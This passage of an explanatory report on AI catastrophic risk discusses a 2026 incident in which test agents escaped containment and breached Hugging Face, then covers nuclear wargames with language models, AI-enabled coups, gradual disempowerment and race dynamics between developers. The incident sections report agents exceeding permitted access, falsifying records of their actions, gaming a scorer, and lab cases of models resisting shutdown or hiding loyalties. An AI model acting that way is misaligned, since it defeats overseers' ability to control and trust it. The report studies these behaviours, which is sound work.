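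The attack mostly ended by accident. At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. Meanwhile, agents turned back to OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details and was told they already had been. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

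The known damage was small. Scientific American reports that the intruders accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and that Hugging Face found no sign of changes to its public models.

The figures on motive are rougher than those on participation. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of their inquiry and could remove confidential details from the report. They relied on AI agents to read most of the about 1,300 transcripts, many of which were millions of words long. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, and the investigators say they cannot rule out that it misled them.

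### Careless security or a problem with training

On 21 September 2026, the panel published its brief on the incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which offers two interpretations. The default one, which the panel also calls the immediate lesson, is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities. The more serious one is that current training methods can give agents unintended goals, and that such agents may knowingly break safety rules and hide what they are doing. The panel does not predict severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

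Much evidence supports the first reading. An OpenAI team had noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI had software that monitors its models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of this software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. Both claims are OpenAI's own, since the METR inquiry did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards.

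Newport goes further in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, arguing that there was no rogue agent. In Newport's account, OpenAI built a system to break into computers, gave it a test that rewarded doing so, and left it unsupervised. Haldar similarly calls the incident more a systems problem than an alignment problem.

This explains the agents' escape better than what they did next. The task named one target and one permitted method, and the agents' reasoning shows that many of them had recognised the limit. OpenAI also found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had reinforced the cheating. It thinks this may have contributed to the behaviour in July, but this is unproven. Other companies' agents have misbehaved too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent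 root cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded 44 cases in which leading companies' agents worked against what their users wanted, escaped from a test environment or falsified results.

The brief's claim that the agents went "to extreme lengths to conceal the evidence" of cheating is stronger than the evidence supports. Wijk and colleagues confirm that agents worked hard on ways to falsify the record of their actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts contain some falsified entries. But these falsifications were small tests, and the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer that did not exist. They rarely reasoned about how to escape human notice.

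The two readings are compatible, and CyberScoop reports that OpenAI called the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security. Other companies can copy the repairs if poor isolation was the whole problem, but if training produces the goals, good isolation just delays further breaches and has to work against agents that keep getting better at finding the gaps. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents.

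### From an escaped test to a global catastrophe

Nothing that happened in July came near any threshold for a global catastrophe. An incident of this kind would have to go through several further steps to reach one, and there is little evidence for most of them.

| Step | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Agents pursue an outcome that nobody assigned to them | Documented in July 2026 and in other incidents |
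| They get past technical controls and into outside systems | Documented, in tests with reduced safeguards |
| They hide their activity from the people in charge | Partial: small falsifications, aimed at an automated scorer |
| They keep running when their developer tries to stop them | Laboratory tests only; otherwise conjecture |
| They gain control of something with worldwide reach, such as weapons, infrastructure or large sums of money | Conjecture |
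| People fail to regain control before the damage is global | Conjecture |

The July incident differs most from the scenarios that worry researchers at the fourth step. OpenAI could not reliably direct or constrain its agents, which meets part of the panel's definition, but it could still stop them once it knew what they were doing. The agents depended on OpenAI's machines, and most of the attack ended when most of their runs did on 12 July. Some evidence of resistance to shutdown comes from laboratories. According to Rudaw, the panel's preliminary report of July 2026 noted that AI systems in controlled settings had overridden their own safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Such tests show that the behaviour can occur, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use or whether it would succeed.

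Only argument supports the last two steps. An agent working towards almost any outcome has a use for money, computing power and freedom from interference, so a sufficiently capable one might seek all three and treat human correction as an obstacle. This reasoning is logically sound, but it leaves open how capable the agent would have to be and why banks, armies and cloud companies would fail to notice what it was doing.

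Much of the disagreement about the overall risk comes from these later steps. If the first two steps are certain and each of the other four has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the chance of catastrophe is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each of the four has a 10% chance, it is 0.01%. These illustrative figures show how people who accept the same evidence from July can reach estimates that differ by a factor of hundreds. The chances of the steps also tend to rise together, since an agent able to hide from its developer is probably also better at surviving a shutdown.

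In *'Warning shots' for AI*, one of the more worried assessments, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours thinks loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years, though it grants that the incidents so far have not done significant damage. One of the METR investigators, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* offers a way to track steps towards loss of control instead of forecasting them, using warning levels from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental compromise of control mechanisms). The institute's exercises with a simulated incident in 2025 suggested that monitoring and response already lagged well behind the models.

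### The case against expecting loss of control

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most developed sceptical argument. They expect AI to change the world as much as electricity or the internet did, and about as slowly, because organisations take decades to reorganise around a new technology. They distinguish capability from power, arguing that a system may be very good at many things and still control nothing, since people decide what it can access. In their view, a misaligned system could cause a catastrophe only if somebody gave it great power before it had proved trustworthy with a little. A system that badly misread its instructions would fail at minor jobs first, so nobody would buy it for major ones.

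Narayanan and Kapoor also think the debate pays too much attention to what a model "wants". Engineers have long kept unreliable components safe by granting each one only the access it needs, monitoring it, and installing fail-safes that cut it off. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI systems as another engineering problem, though an important one.

The July incident supports this view. OpenAI lacked most of the standard precautions Narayanan and Kapoor describe, and by the company's account those precautions would have worked. But their filter applies to products, and the model behind most of the attack was never going to become one. It had not earned trust in small matters, and OpenAI did not knowingly give it power. It took access during an internal test, before any customer could have rejected it. A defender of their position could reply that laboratories are workplaces too and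 should follow the same engineering rules. That is probably right, but safety would then depend on the discipline of a few companies, which competition may weaken.

The panel also asks whether safeguards designed today will work once agents can understand them and plan around them. A fuse doesn't face this problem, because the circuit it protects can't understand it. How much this matters for AI depends on future capabilities, so the evidence from July can't settle it.

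Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, doubts that those capabilities will come from language models. He thinks such models learn mostly from text, lack a working picture of the physical world, and produce output piece by piece without real planning. He also argues that if each piece has a chance e of going wrong beyond repair, an output of n pieces is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate, an output of 100 pieces is right about 37% of the time, and an output of 1,000 pieces is almost never right. He expects machines of a different design to reach human-level intelligence eventually, and thinks engineers can build objectives and limits into them.

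The calculation's weak point is its assumption that mistakes are beyond repair. An agent that runs a program, reads the error and tries again repairs many of its mistakes. The July agents kept complicated projects going for days and could hand unfinished work to one another. But their planning was flawed. They misunderstood the test, overwrote one another's work, made confident predictions that failed, and broke into another company for information they did not need. LeCun's doubts are a weak objection to the first two steps in the table, which have already happened, but a much stronger one to the last two, which would probably require carrying out sound plans for months against resistance.

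### What experts estimate

In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers on this question, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). It collected answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. One group gave a median probability of 5%, and a mean of about 16%, that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another group, asked about the same outcome resulting from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", gave a median of 10% and a mean of about 19%.

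Those answers can't both be right, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause such an outcome. Mentioning a specific cause in a question may make the outcome easier to imagine. Only about 15% of the invited researchers took part, and knowing how to build AI systems does not make someone good at forecasting their effects. The survey shows that concern about extinction is common among specialists, but it can't establish that the probability is 5% or 10%.

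People with good forecasting records give lower estimates than AI specialists do. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters, who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. For a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and about 2%. These questions covered all AI disasters, including those caused by deliberate misuse. Participants exchanged arguments for months, but the two groups' estimates hardly converged.

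The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 gave no numerical probability for loss of control. According to e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, the report found that some experts consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest likelihood that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. Bengio, who led the report, said at the time that AI agents could not yet plan over the long term. All these surveys and judgements predate the summer of 2026, so none reflects what several hundred agents managed to do in four days.

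## Military instability, concentrated power and economic disruption

AI could damage the international order even if every system did what its operators wanted and no terrorist used one. Armed forces could adopt it in ways that make war more likely, a small group could use it to take over a state, and companies could use it to replace workers faster than economies can adjust. Safeguards against misuse or escape would do little to prevent these harms, because the systems' own operators would cause them.

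### How AI could make nuclear war more likely

Several armed forces already use AI to analyse intelligence and recommend actions to commanders. According to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026), this speeds up military decisions, which leaves less time for human judgement and pushes rivals to adopt similar systems. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. However, the people making those decisions could still depend on software for information about what is happening.

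Time matters because most warnings of a nuclear attack are false. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives one false alarm every 1,000 days, and the chance of a real attack each day is one in a million. Only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. An officer with half an hour can check the alarm against a second source, but an officer with two minutes may have to rely on the warning system alone. AI might reduce false alarms, but even if it cut them tenfold, about 99 in 100 alarms would still be false. Officers would then see a false alarm roughly every 27 years instead of every three, so they might be less inclined to doubt one.

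States can also mistake an attack unrelated to nuclear weapons for an attack on their nuclear forces. Just before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, a cyber operation disrupted satellite internet access across Ukraine, and Western governments attributed it to Russia. If a similar operation hit a satellite that also carried nuclear orders, its owner could not easily tell whether the attacker wanted to cut off an army's internet or disable a nuclear force. Wilfred Wan of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, writing for the Global Challenges Foundation, finds this mixing of nuclear and conventional missions arguably more worrying than the use of AI in nuclear command systems, which diplomats have focused on.

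Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike forces, the weapons that would survive an enemy's first attack and could be used to retaliate. A state that trusts these forces can wait during a crisis. AI could weaken that trust by combining satellite images, radar and sonar to find mobile launchers and submarines. Even if this tracking did not work, a government that believed its weapons were exposed would have a reason to use them early.

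In June 2025, Ukrainian drones damaged more than 40 Russian strategic bombers. Wan thinks AI had probably helped to train the drones. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but Wan argues that the result could have been far worse if Moscow had seen the operation as a Western attempt to weaken its nuclear forces. The episode is some evidence that a nuclear power can tolerate such a loss. However, bombers are only one part of Russia's nuclear forces, and a threat to its submarines would be harder to accept.

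Once activated, autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human decisions. They can behave unpredictably in situations unlike those in their training data, and an enemy may hack them. When opposing forces both use them, the weapons may react to each other faster than any commander can follow, as trading algorithms did in the 2010 stock market crash, and cause irreversible damage such as the sinking of a warship. Leaders may also go to war more readily if they expect to lose machines instead of soldiers. Talks on autonomous weapons have been under way at the United Nations for years.

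### What wargames with language models show

Some researchers simulate AI-advised nuclear crises because they have no real ones to study. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, against one another and against copies of themselves. On each turn, each side announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action could differ from the announced intention, and the options ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one.

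At least one side used nuclear signals, such as alerts or demonstrations, in every game, and both sides did so in 95% of games. Far fewer games ended in nuclear war. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level of escalation.

| Model | Use of battlefield nuclear weapons, or higher | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes, or higher | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
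| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% (simulated accidents only) |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 reached the level of battlefield nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effects of the two.

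Jensen and colleagues tested eight models with single decisions instead of long games. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers varied the country making the decision and some of the wording. They gave each model the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

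Both experiments used GPT-5.2, so the difference in results probably comes more from the experiments' design than from the models. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, independent of the other turns, it would use them at least once in about 28% of such games. The rest of the gap may come from the deadlines, the aggressive traits written into some of the leaders' profiles, and the pressure of a contest that always produced a winner.

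The models' inconsistency is more relevant to anyone who might use one as an adviser. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked once would see only one of those answers. Models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (about 10%). Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some states do have more aggressive nuclear doctrines.

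Neither experiment shows what a real government would do. A leader has advisers, allies and a public to consider, and knows that people will die if the decision is wrong. Neither experiment had human players for comparison. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier wargame in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts, but that wargame offered no nuclear options. Their own test left out common diplomatic moves such as consulting allies or asking for more information. When they added "none of the above" in a small follow-up, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Developers have also released stronger models since then. A more useful experiment would give AI advice to some human officials and not to others, and compare their decisions.

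A nuclear war between major powers could kill far more than 10 million people, the 2008 threshold for a global catastrophe. AI is a contributing cause because it makes such a war more likely, though nobody has measured by how much. Even a small increase would matter. If the yearly chance of nuclear war were 0.5% and AI raised it to 0.6%, the chance over 50 years would rise from about 22% to 26%. A conventional war fought with autonomous weapons could also kill 10 million people, but the weapons would again be a contributing cause, since both world wars killed that many without them.

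### Seizing power without soldiers

Anyone who tries to seize a country by force needs soldiers to obey and officials to keep the state running, and if enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. In August 1991, the plotters who detained the Soviet president Mikhail Gorbachev gave up within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how AI could remove this check. The report points out that even dictators now depend on other people to stay in power, but a leader whose AI systems could do the work of soldiers and civil servants would not.

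Davidson and his co-authors identify three risk factors:

- **An AI workforce loyal to one leader.** If a president replaced officials with systems that obeyed only the president, nobody would be left to refuse an illegal order.
- **Secret loyalties.** Someone inside a developer could train a model to behave normally but serve that person when it mattered. A government might then install the model throughout its armed forces without knowing.
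- **Exclusive access.** A few people could have the only AI capable of planning a coup, designing new weapons or disabling an opponent's networks.

They consider the heads of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely perpetrators, and think a coup could happen even in an established democracy. Secret loyalties would be hard to find by testing. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warns in its preliminary report that models may recognise when someone is testing them, and a model with a hidden purpose could then behave well until the test ended.

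The argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. Today's systems come closest in cyber offence, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 planned badly. Physical force is a bigger obstacle, because replacing an army would take huge numbers of armed robots or drones, which would be hard to build in secret. Opponents would probably also have capable AI, unless one group had gained a long lead. These objections make such a coup unlikely soon, but they weaken as armed forces automate for ordinary military reasons.

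AI systems that reliably follow orders are less likely to escape human control and are safer in most respects, but they are also what the leader of a coup would need. Developers therefore have to decide whose orders a system should refuse, as well as how to make it obey. For example, a military system could require several officials to approve certain actions, and independent auditors could check that nobody had given one person a way to bypass the rule.

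A coup in one country would become a global catastrophe if the new rulers used the AI behind the coup to dominate other states, and it would be existential in Bostrom's sense if nobody could ever remove them. A coup that stayed within one country could still be terrible for its people, and it would make other catastrophes more likely. For example, even a failed coup in a nuclear-armed state could leave its rivals unsure who controlled the weapons.

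### Losing influence gradually

People could lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that incremental progress in AI could erode human influence over the main systems of society to the point of existential catastrophe, even without hostile AI or any single transformative advance.

Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. When a machine can do a job better or more cheaply, the employer has a reason to replace the worker, and a competitor that refuses to do the same may go out of business. Each replacement also slightly reduces the bargaining power workers have through strikes, votes and the taxes they pay.

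Full automation could reduce revenue from wage taxes even as the economy grows. The UN panel cites a scenario of full automation in which output grows about tenfold while labour's share of income falls from around 60% towards zero. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, workers earn 60 of them, and the government taxes wages at 30%, collecting 18 units. If output rose to 1,000 units but workers earned only 1% of it, the same tax would raise 3 units. The government would then depend on the machines' owners for revenue and have less reason to listen to everyone else.

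That outcome is not inevitable. Norway stayed a democracy after it found oil, although its institutions were already strong before the oil revenue began. Voters could tax the owners of AI, as Norway taxes its oil companies, but they would have to do it while they still had enough political influence to demand it.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones. In a decisive catastrophe, AI causes disaster abruptly, as when a very capable system quickly seizes control. In an accumulative one, as Chin describes it, less severe disruptions weaken a society's resilience until some critical event triggers the catastrophe. For example, fabricated videos might make people distrust election results while frequent cyberattacks drain public budgets and layoffs cut tax revenue. A pandemic that the country could once have handled, even one unrelated to AI,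 might then bring down its government.

This account leaves out how societies recover. Banks improve their security after a fraud, and laid-off workers find other jobs. Damage accumulates only if it arrives faster than people can repair it, and nobody has measured either rate for AI. Without those measurements, almost any bad news can seem to confirm the account. The UN panel says that how individuals' use of AI leads to effects on whole societies remains poorly understood.

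*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues both assume that AI will keep advancing while the society around it deteriorates. That assumption is doubtful because frontier AI depends on investors, power stations and a long supply chain for chips, all of which a serious economic or political crisis could disrupt. Angry voters could also elect governments that restrict AI. The process might therefore slow down before it became irreversible, though a crisis severe enough to stop AI development would itself do great harm.

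Decisive and accumulative catastrophes are also not sharply distinct. An accumulative catastrophe still ends with a trigger, and a sudden seizure of control would be much easier after people had spent years giving AI systems access and had stopped checking the systems' work. The distinction is more useful for choosing remedies, because testing a model before release may prevent a sudden disaster but can't show how ten years of ordinary use will affect a tax system.

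Permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe under the broad definition, but the evidence so far shows only some of the conditions that could lead to it. For now, it makes more sense to treat accumulated damage as a vulnerability to other shocks.

### Jobs and growth

The evidence on jobs so far is mixed. The UN panel contrasts two studies from 2025. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a roughly 15% relative decline in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found effects close to zero on employment, hours and wages in Denmark.

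Both studies could be right. A relative decline compares one group with another, so it does not mean that 15% of young workers lost their jobs. If employment in the comparison group grew by 10%, for example, a 6.5% fall in the exposed group would produce that gap. Some employers may also have hired fewer beginners while keeping experienced staff, which would hardly show in an average for all workers. The panel thinks differences between national institutions could explain why the same technology has had different effects. It also warns that some companies exaggerate the role of AI when they announce layoffs.

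Forecasts for the whole economy differ even more. Conservative estimates are that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by under 1% over ten years. Other forecasters expect output to be 5% to 7% higher over the same period. In a survey, economists, AI specialists and experienced forecasters disagreed mainly about how labour markets would absorb AI, rather than how fast AI would advance. It is somewhat reassuring that about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940, but those jobs took decades to appear, which is too slow to help young people who are out of work now.

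The world produces somewhat more than $100 trillion of goods and services a year, so a 1% loss lasting ten years would reach the 2008 threshold for a global catastrophe of $10 trillion. But most forecasts show AI raising output, and the threshold does not account for how the gains are distributed. An employment shock would therefore probably not be a global catastrophe in itself. It could still make one more likely if it left governments short of money or brought to power leaders who blamed other countries for the job losses.

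### Who has the computing power

The gains may also go to very few countries. In 2025, the United States had 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest known AI supercomputers and China had 15%, according to the UN panel. All other countries together had the remaining 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Private companies developed 91% of all these models.

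These figures cover only known machines and show where they are, not who owns or rents them. A researcher in Nairobi can use a data centre in Virginia, but the owner can cut off access, or the American government can order it to. The panel notes that a country able to withdraw computing power can use this to coerce others. Open-weight models reduce this dependence, although someone still needs suitable hardware to run them.

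The chip supply is even more concentrated. The panel names three companies that each hold at least 80% of the world market for one essential step: NVIDIA for designing AI chips, TSMC for making the most advanced chips, and ASML for the machines that print the finest circuits. A war or earthquake that stopped TSMC's factories in Taiwan would affect users everywhere.

The National quotes Maria Ressa, the panel's co-chair, as saying that "the power is concentrating". Concentrated power makes some catastrophes easier to cause, though it is not one in itself. Fewer people would have to take part in an AI-enabled coup, and one accident or one government's decision can interrupt services in many countries at once.

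### Why many poorer states put these risks first

Many developing countries have worried more about being denied access to AI than about suffering catastrophic harm from it. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation was on the team that negotiated the Global Digital Compact, the UN's agreement on digital cooperation. She told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg that developing countries wanted to talk about access, capacity and development, after the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 had set back their progress. Some asked whether talk of safety was a way to keep the technology from them. They feared a repeat of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which five recognised nuclear powers have kept their weapons while the other members promise never to acquire any.

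Definitions of global catastrophe can also exclude the events that matter most to a small country. If everyone in a country of 20 million died, the world would lose 0.25% of its population, a fortieth of the 10% that some researchers require for a global catastrophe. The collapse of that country's main export industry would barely reduce world output. Its government has good reason to treat either event as the worst that could happen.

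Some harms are already occurring. The UN panel reports that machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. The panel also finds that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data. A health minister can measure such errors and act on them this year.

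The same minister can do very little about a frontier model in California. Most countries lack the expertise to assess such models, and 118 of them, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. They have even less influence over military risks. Wan observes that talks on nuclear and strategic issues centre on the traditional powers and leave little room for states without nuclear weapons. The UN panel can't help much either, because the resolution that created it limits its work to non-military AI.

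But poorer countries have at least as much to lose from the most extreme risks. Their citizens would die in a human extinction too, and an engineered pandemic would probably do the most damage where hospitals are weakest. A government can believe this and still put development first, because it has more power to improve a clinic than to supervise a foreign company, and better clinics would also help in a pandemic. Dwan sees the positions moving closer. She says governments now agree more on the need to discuss safety and risk management, and describes this as very new.

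## Why states and companies may not reduce the risk on their own

Governments and companies can agree that frontier AI is dangerous and still build it as fast as they can. Economists call this a collective-action problem: everyone in a group would be better off if all of them held back, but each one gains by going ahead. Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. A state or company that develops AI faster keeps most of the gain, whether in money, influence or military strength.
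2. Going faster means taking less care, which makes a catastrophe more likely.
3. A catastrophe would hurt the cautious as well as the reckless.
4. Nobody has the authority to make all the competitors slow down together.

Each competitor therefore weighs the whole of its own gain against only its own share of the harm.

### A race that leaves both sides worse off

Suppose two states, A and B, each gain 3 units of benefit by racing. Each state that races also adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe in which each state would lose 40 units. Each state therefore loses an average of 2 units (5% of 40) if one state races and 4 units if both do. The table gives A's result first and B's second.

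| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **A races** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B holds back, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. If B races, A gets −1 by racing and −2 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get −1, though each would get 0 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither state is malicious or badly informed, and a promise to hold back doesn't help, because each state gains by breaking it.

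If each racer adds 10 points to the risk instead of 5, each state loses 4 for every state that races, which is more than a racer gains. A state that races alone ends at −1, and if both race, each ends at −5. Each state therefore does better by holding back, whatever the other does.

Racing stops benefiting a state when the risk reaches 7.5 points, where its expected loss equals its gain of 3. Below 3.75 points, both states come out ahead even if both race. The dilemma exists only between those two values. With ten competitors instead of two, the lower value falls to 0.75 points, so a much smaller risk is enough to create the problem.

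Beliefs about risk therefore determine the outcome of the game. Two governments with identical interests will choose differently if one thinks the added risk is 5 points and the other thinks it is 10. Nobody can measure the true figure. Persuading a government that the danger to its own country is large could be as effective as a treaty.

Real states also choose more than once. If each state would respond to cheating by racing from then on, a state that cheats gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, so states that expect many more rounds have a reason to hold back. That reason disappears if a government thinks the winner of this round will dominate all the other states.

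### When restraint depends on trust

The example so far leaves out what a state loses by falling behind. Suppose a state that holds back while its rival races loses a further 3, perhaps because the rival can now coerce it. If each racer adds 10 points of risk, A gets 0 if both hold back, −1 if it races alone, −5 if both race, and −7 if only B races.

A should now hold back if B does and race if B does. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. Neither state wants a race, but each will race if it expects the other to. With these numbers, A should hold back only if it thinks B is at least two-thirds likely to do the same.

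In an assurance game, a state will hold back if it is confident that its rival will too, which is why many proposals for AI agreements depend on verification. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state would gain by racing even if it were certain that its rival would hold back, so it would also have to face a penalty for racing. In the first example, that penalty would have to be larger than 1.

### How much care a racer takes

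Competitors can also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest between *n* teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

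A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 after a disaster. The number *e* represents enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, where none of the *n* teams can do better by changing only its own safety level, *s*. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to a rival. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*.

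They also solve the cases where each team knows its own capability and where all teams know everyone's. Setting μ to 1 in their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

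More enmity between teams always makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. Adding teams does not increase the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team rarely beats many others.

Surprisingly, the danger in the model rises when teams know each other's capabilities. The leader's safety level then equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. A leader therefore takes few precautions when a rival is close behind and can take more when its lead is long. Frontier companies publish their test scores, so their situation is closer to this case than to one in which teams know nothing about their rivals' capabilities. The result doesn't count against inspections of safety measures, because it concerns information about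 teams' capabilities, not their precautions.

The percentages follow from assumptions such as a single winner and a fixed trade-off between speed and safety, so they are not forecasts. Real companies can reduce how much some precautions slow them down.

### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to the precipice model's prediction that the leader's caution depends on the size of its lead.

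A report on pausing AI development, summarised by Fudan University, argues that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind technically and commercially without making the world much safer. The report therefore proposed that leading laboratories in several countries pause at once, with checks that all of them had stopped. In July, the "Pacing the Frontier" letter similarly called for preparations for a possible slowdown, according to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Preparing requires little sacrifice, so the letter is weak evidence of what anyone would give up.

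The pauses that followed fit the argument less well. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped some of its training. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the industry that August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, though he noted there was no formal agreement. In September, OpenAI halted training of its most powerful models after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said this pause hurt its competitive position.

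A company in a pure prisoner's dilemma would not have paused. But both pauses came after incidents, and a developer whose agents attack other organisations can expect investigations and lost customers. Much of the harm would have fallen on OpenAI, so it had a selfish reason to act. The third premise is therefore weaker for small accidents than for catastrophes, where the company responsible would bear only a small share of the total damage.

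Anthropic's decision in November is better evidence against the argument, since no incident forced it. The company delayed its next model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model gains its basic abilities, from November until at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) also reports that after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on making later models more capable. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from capability work to safety and security, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

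However, the six-week delay may have done Anthropic little harm, because smaller research projects continued and the best American models led most rivals by much longer than that. UA.News' Chinese edition, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, reports that Semafor's Reed Albergotti argues a slowdown suits the laboratories because each new model costs far more than the last. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, but this is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay, because a broker recommended the shares and the company joined a stock index on the same day.

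Companies have shown that they will slow down unilaterally for weeks. A better test would be whether a company keeps its pause while a rival overtakes it, and no company had done this by early December 2026.

### Why companies ask for rules

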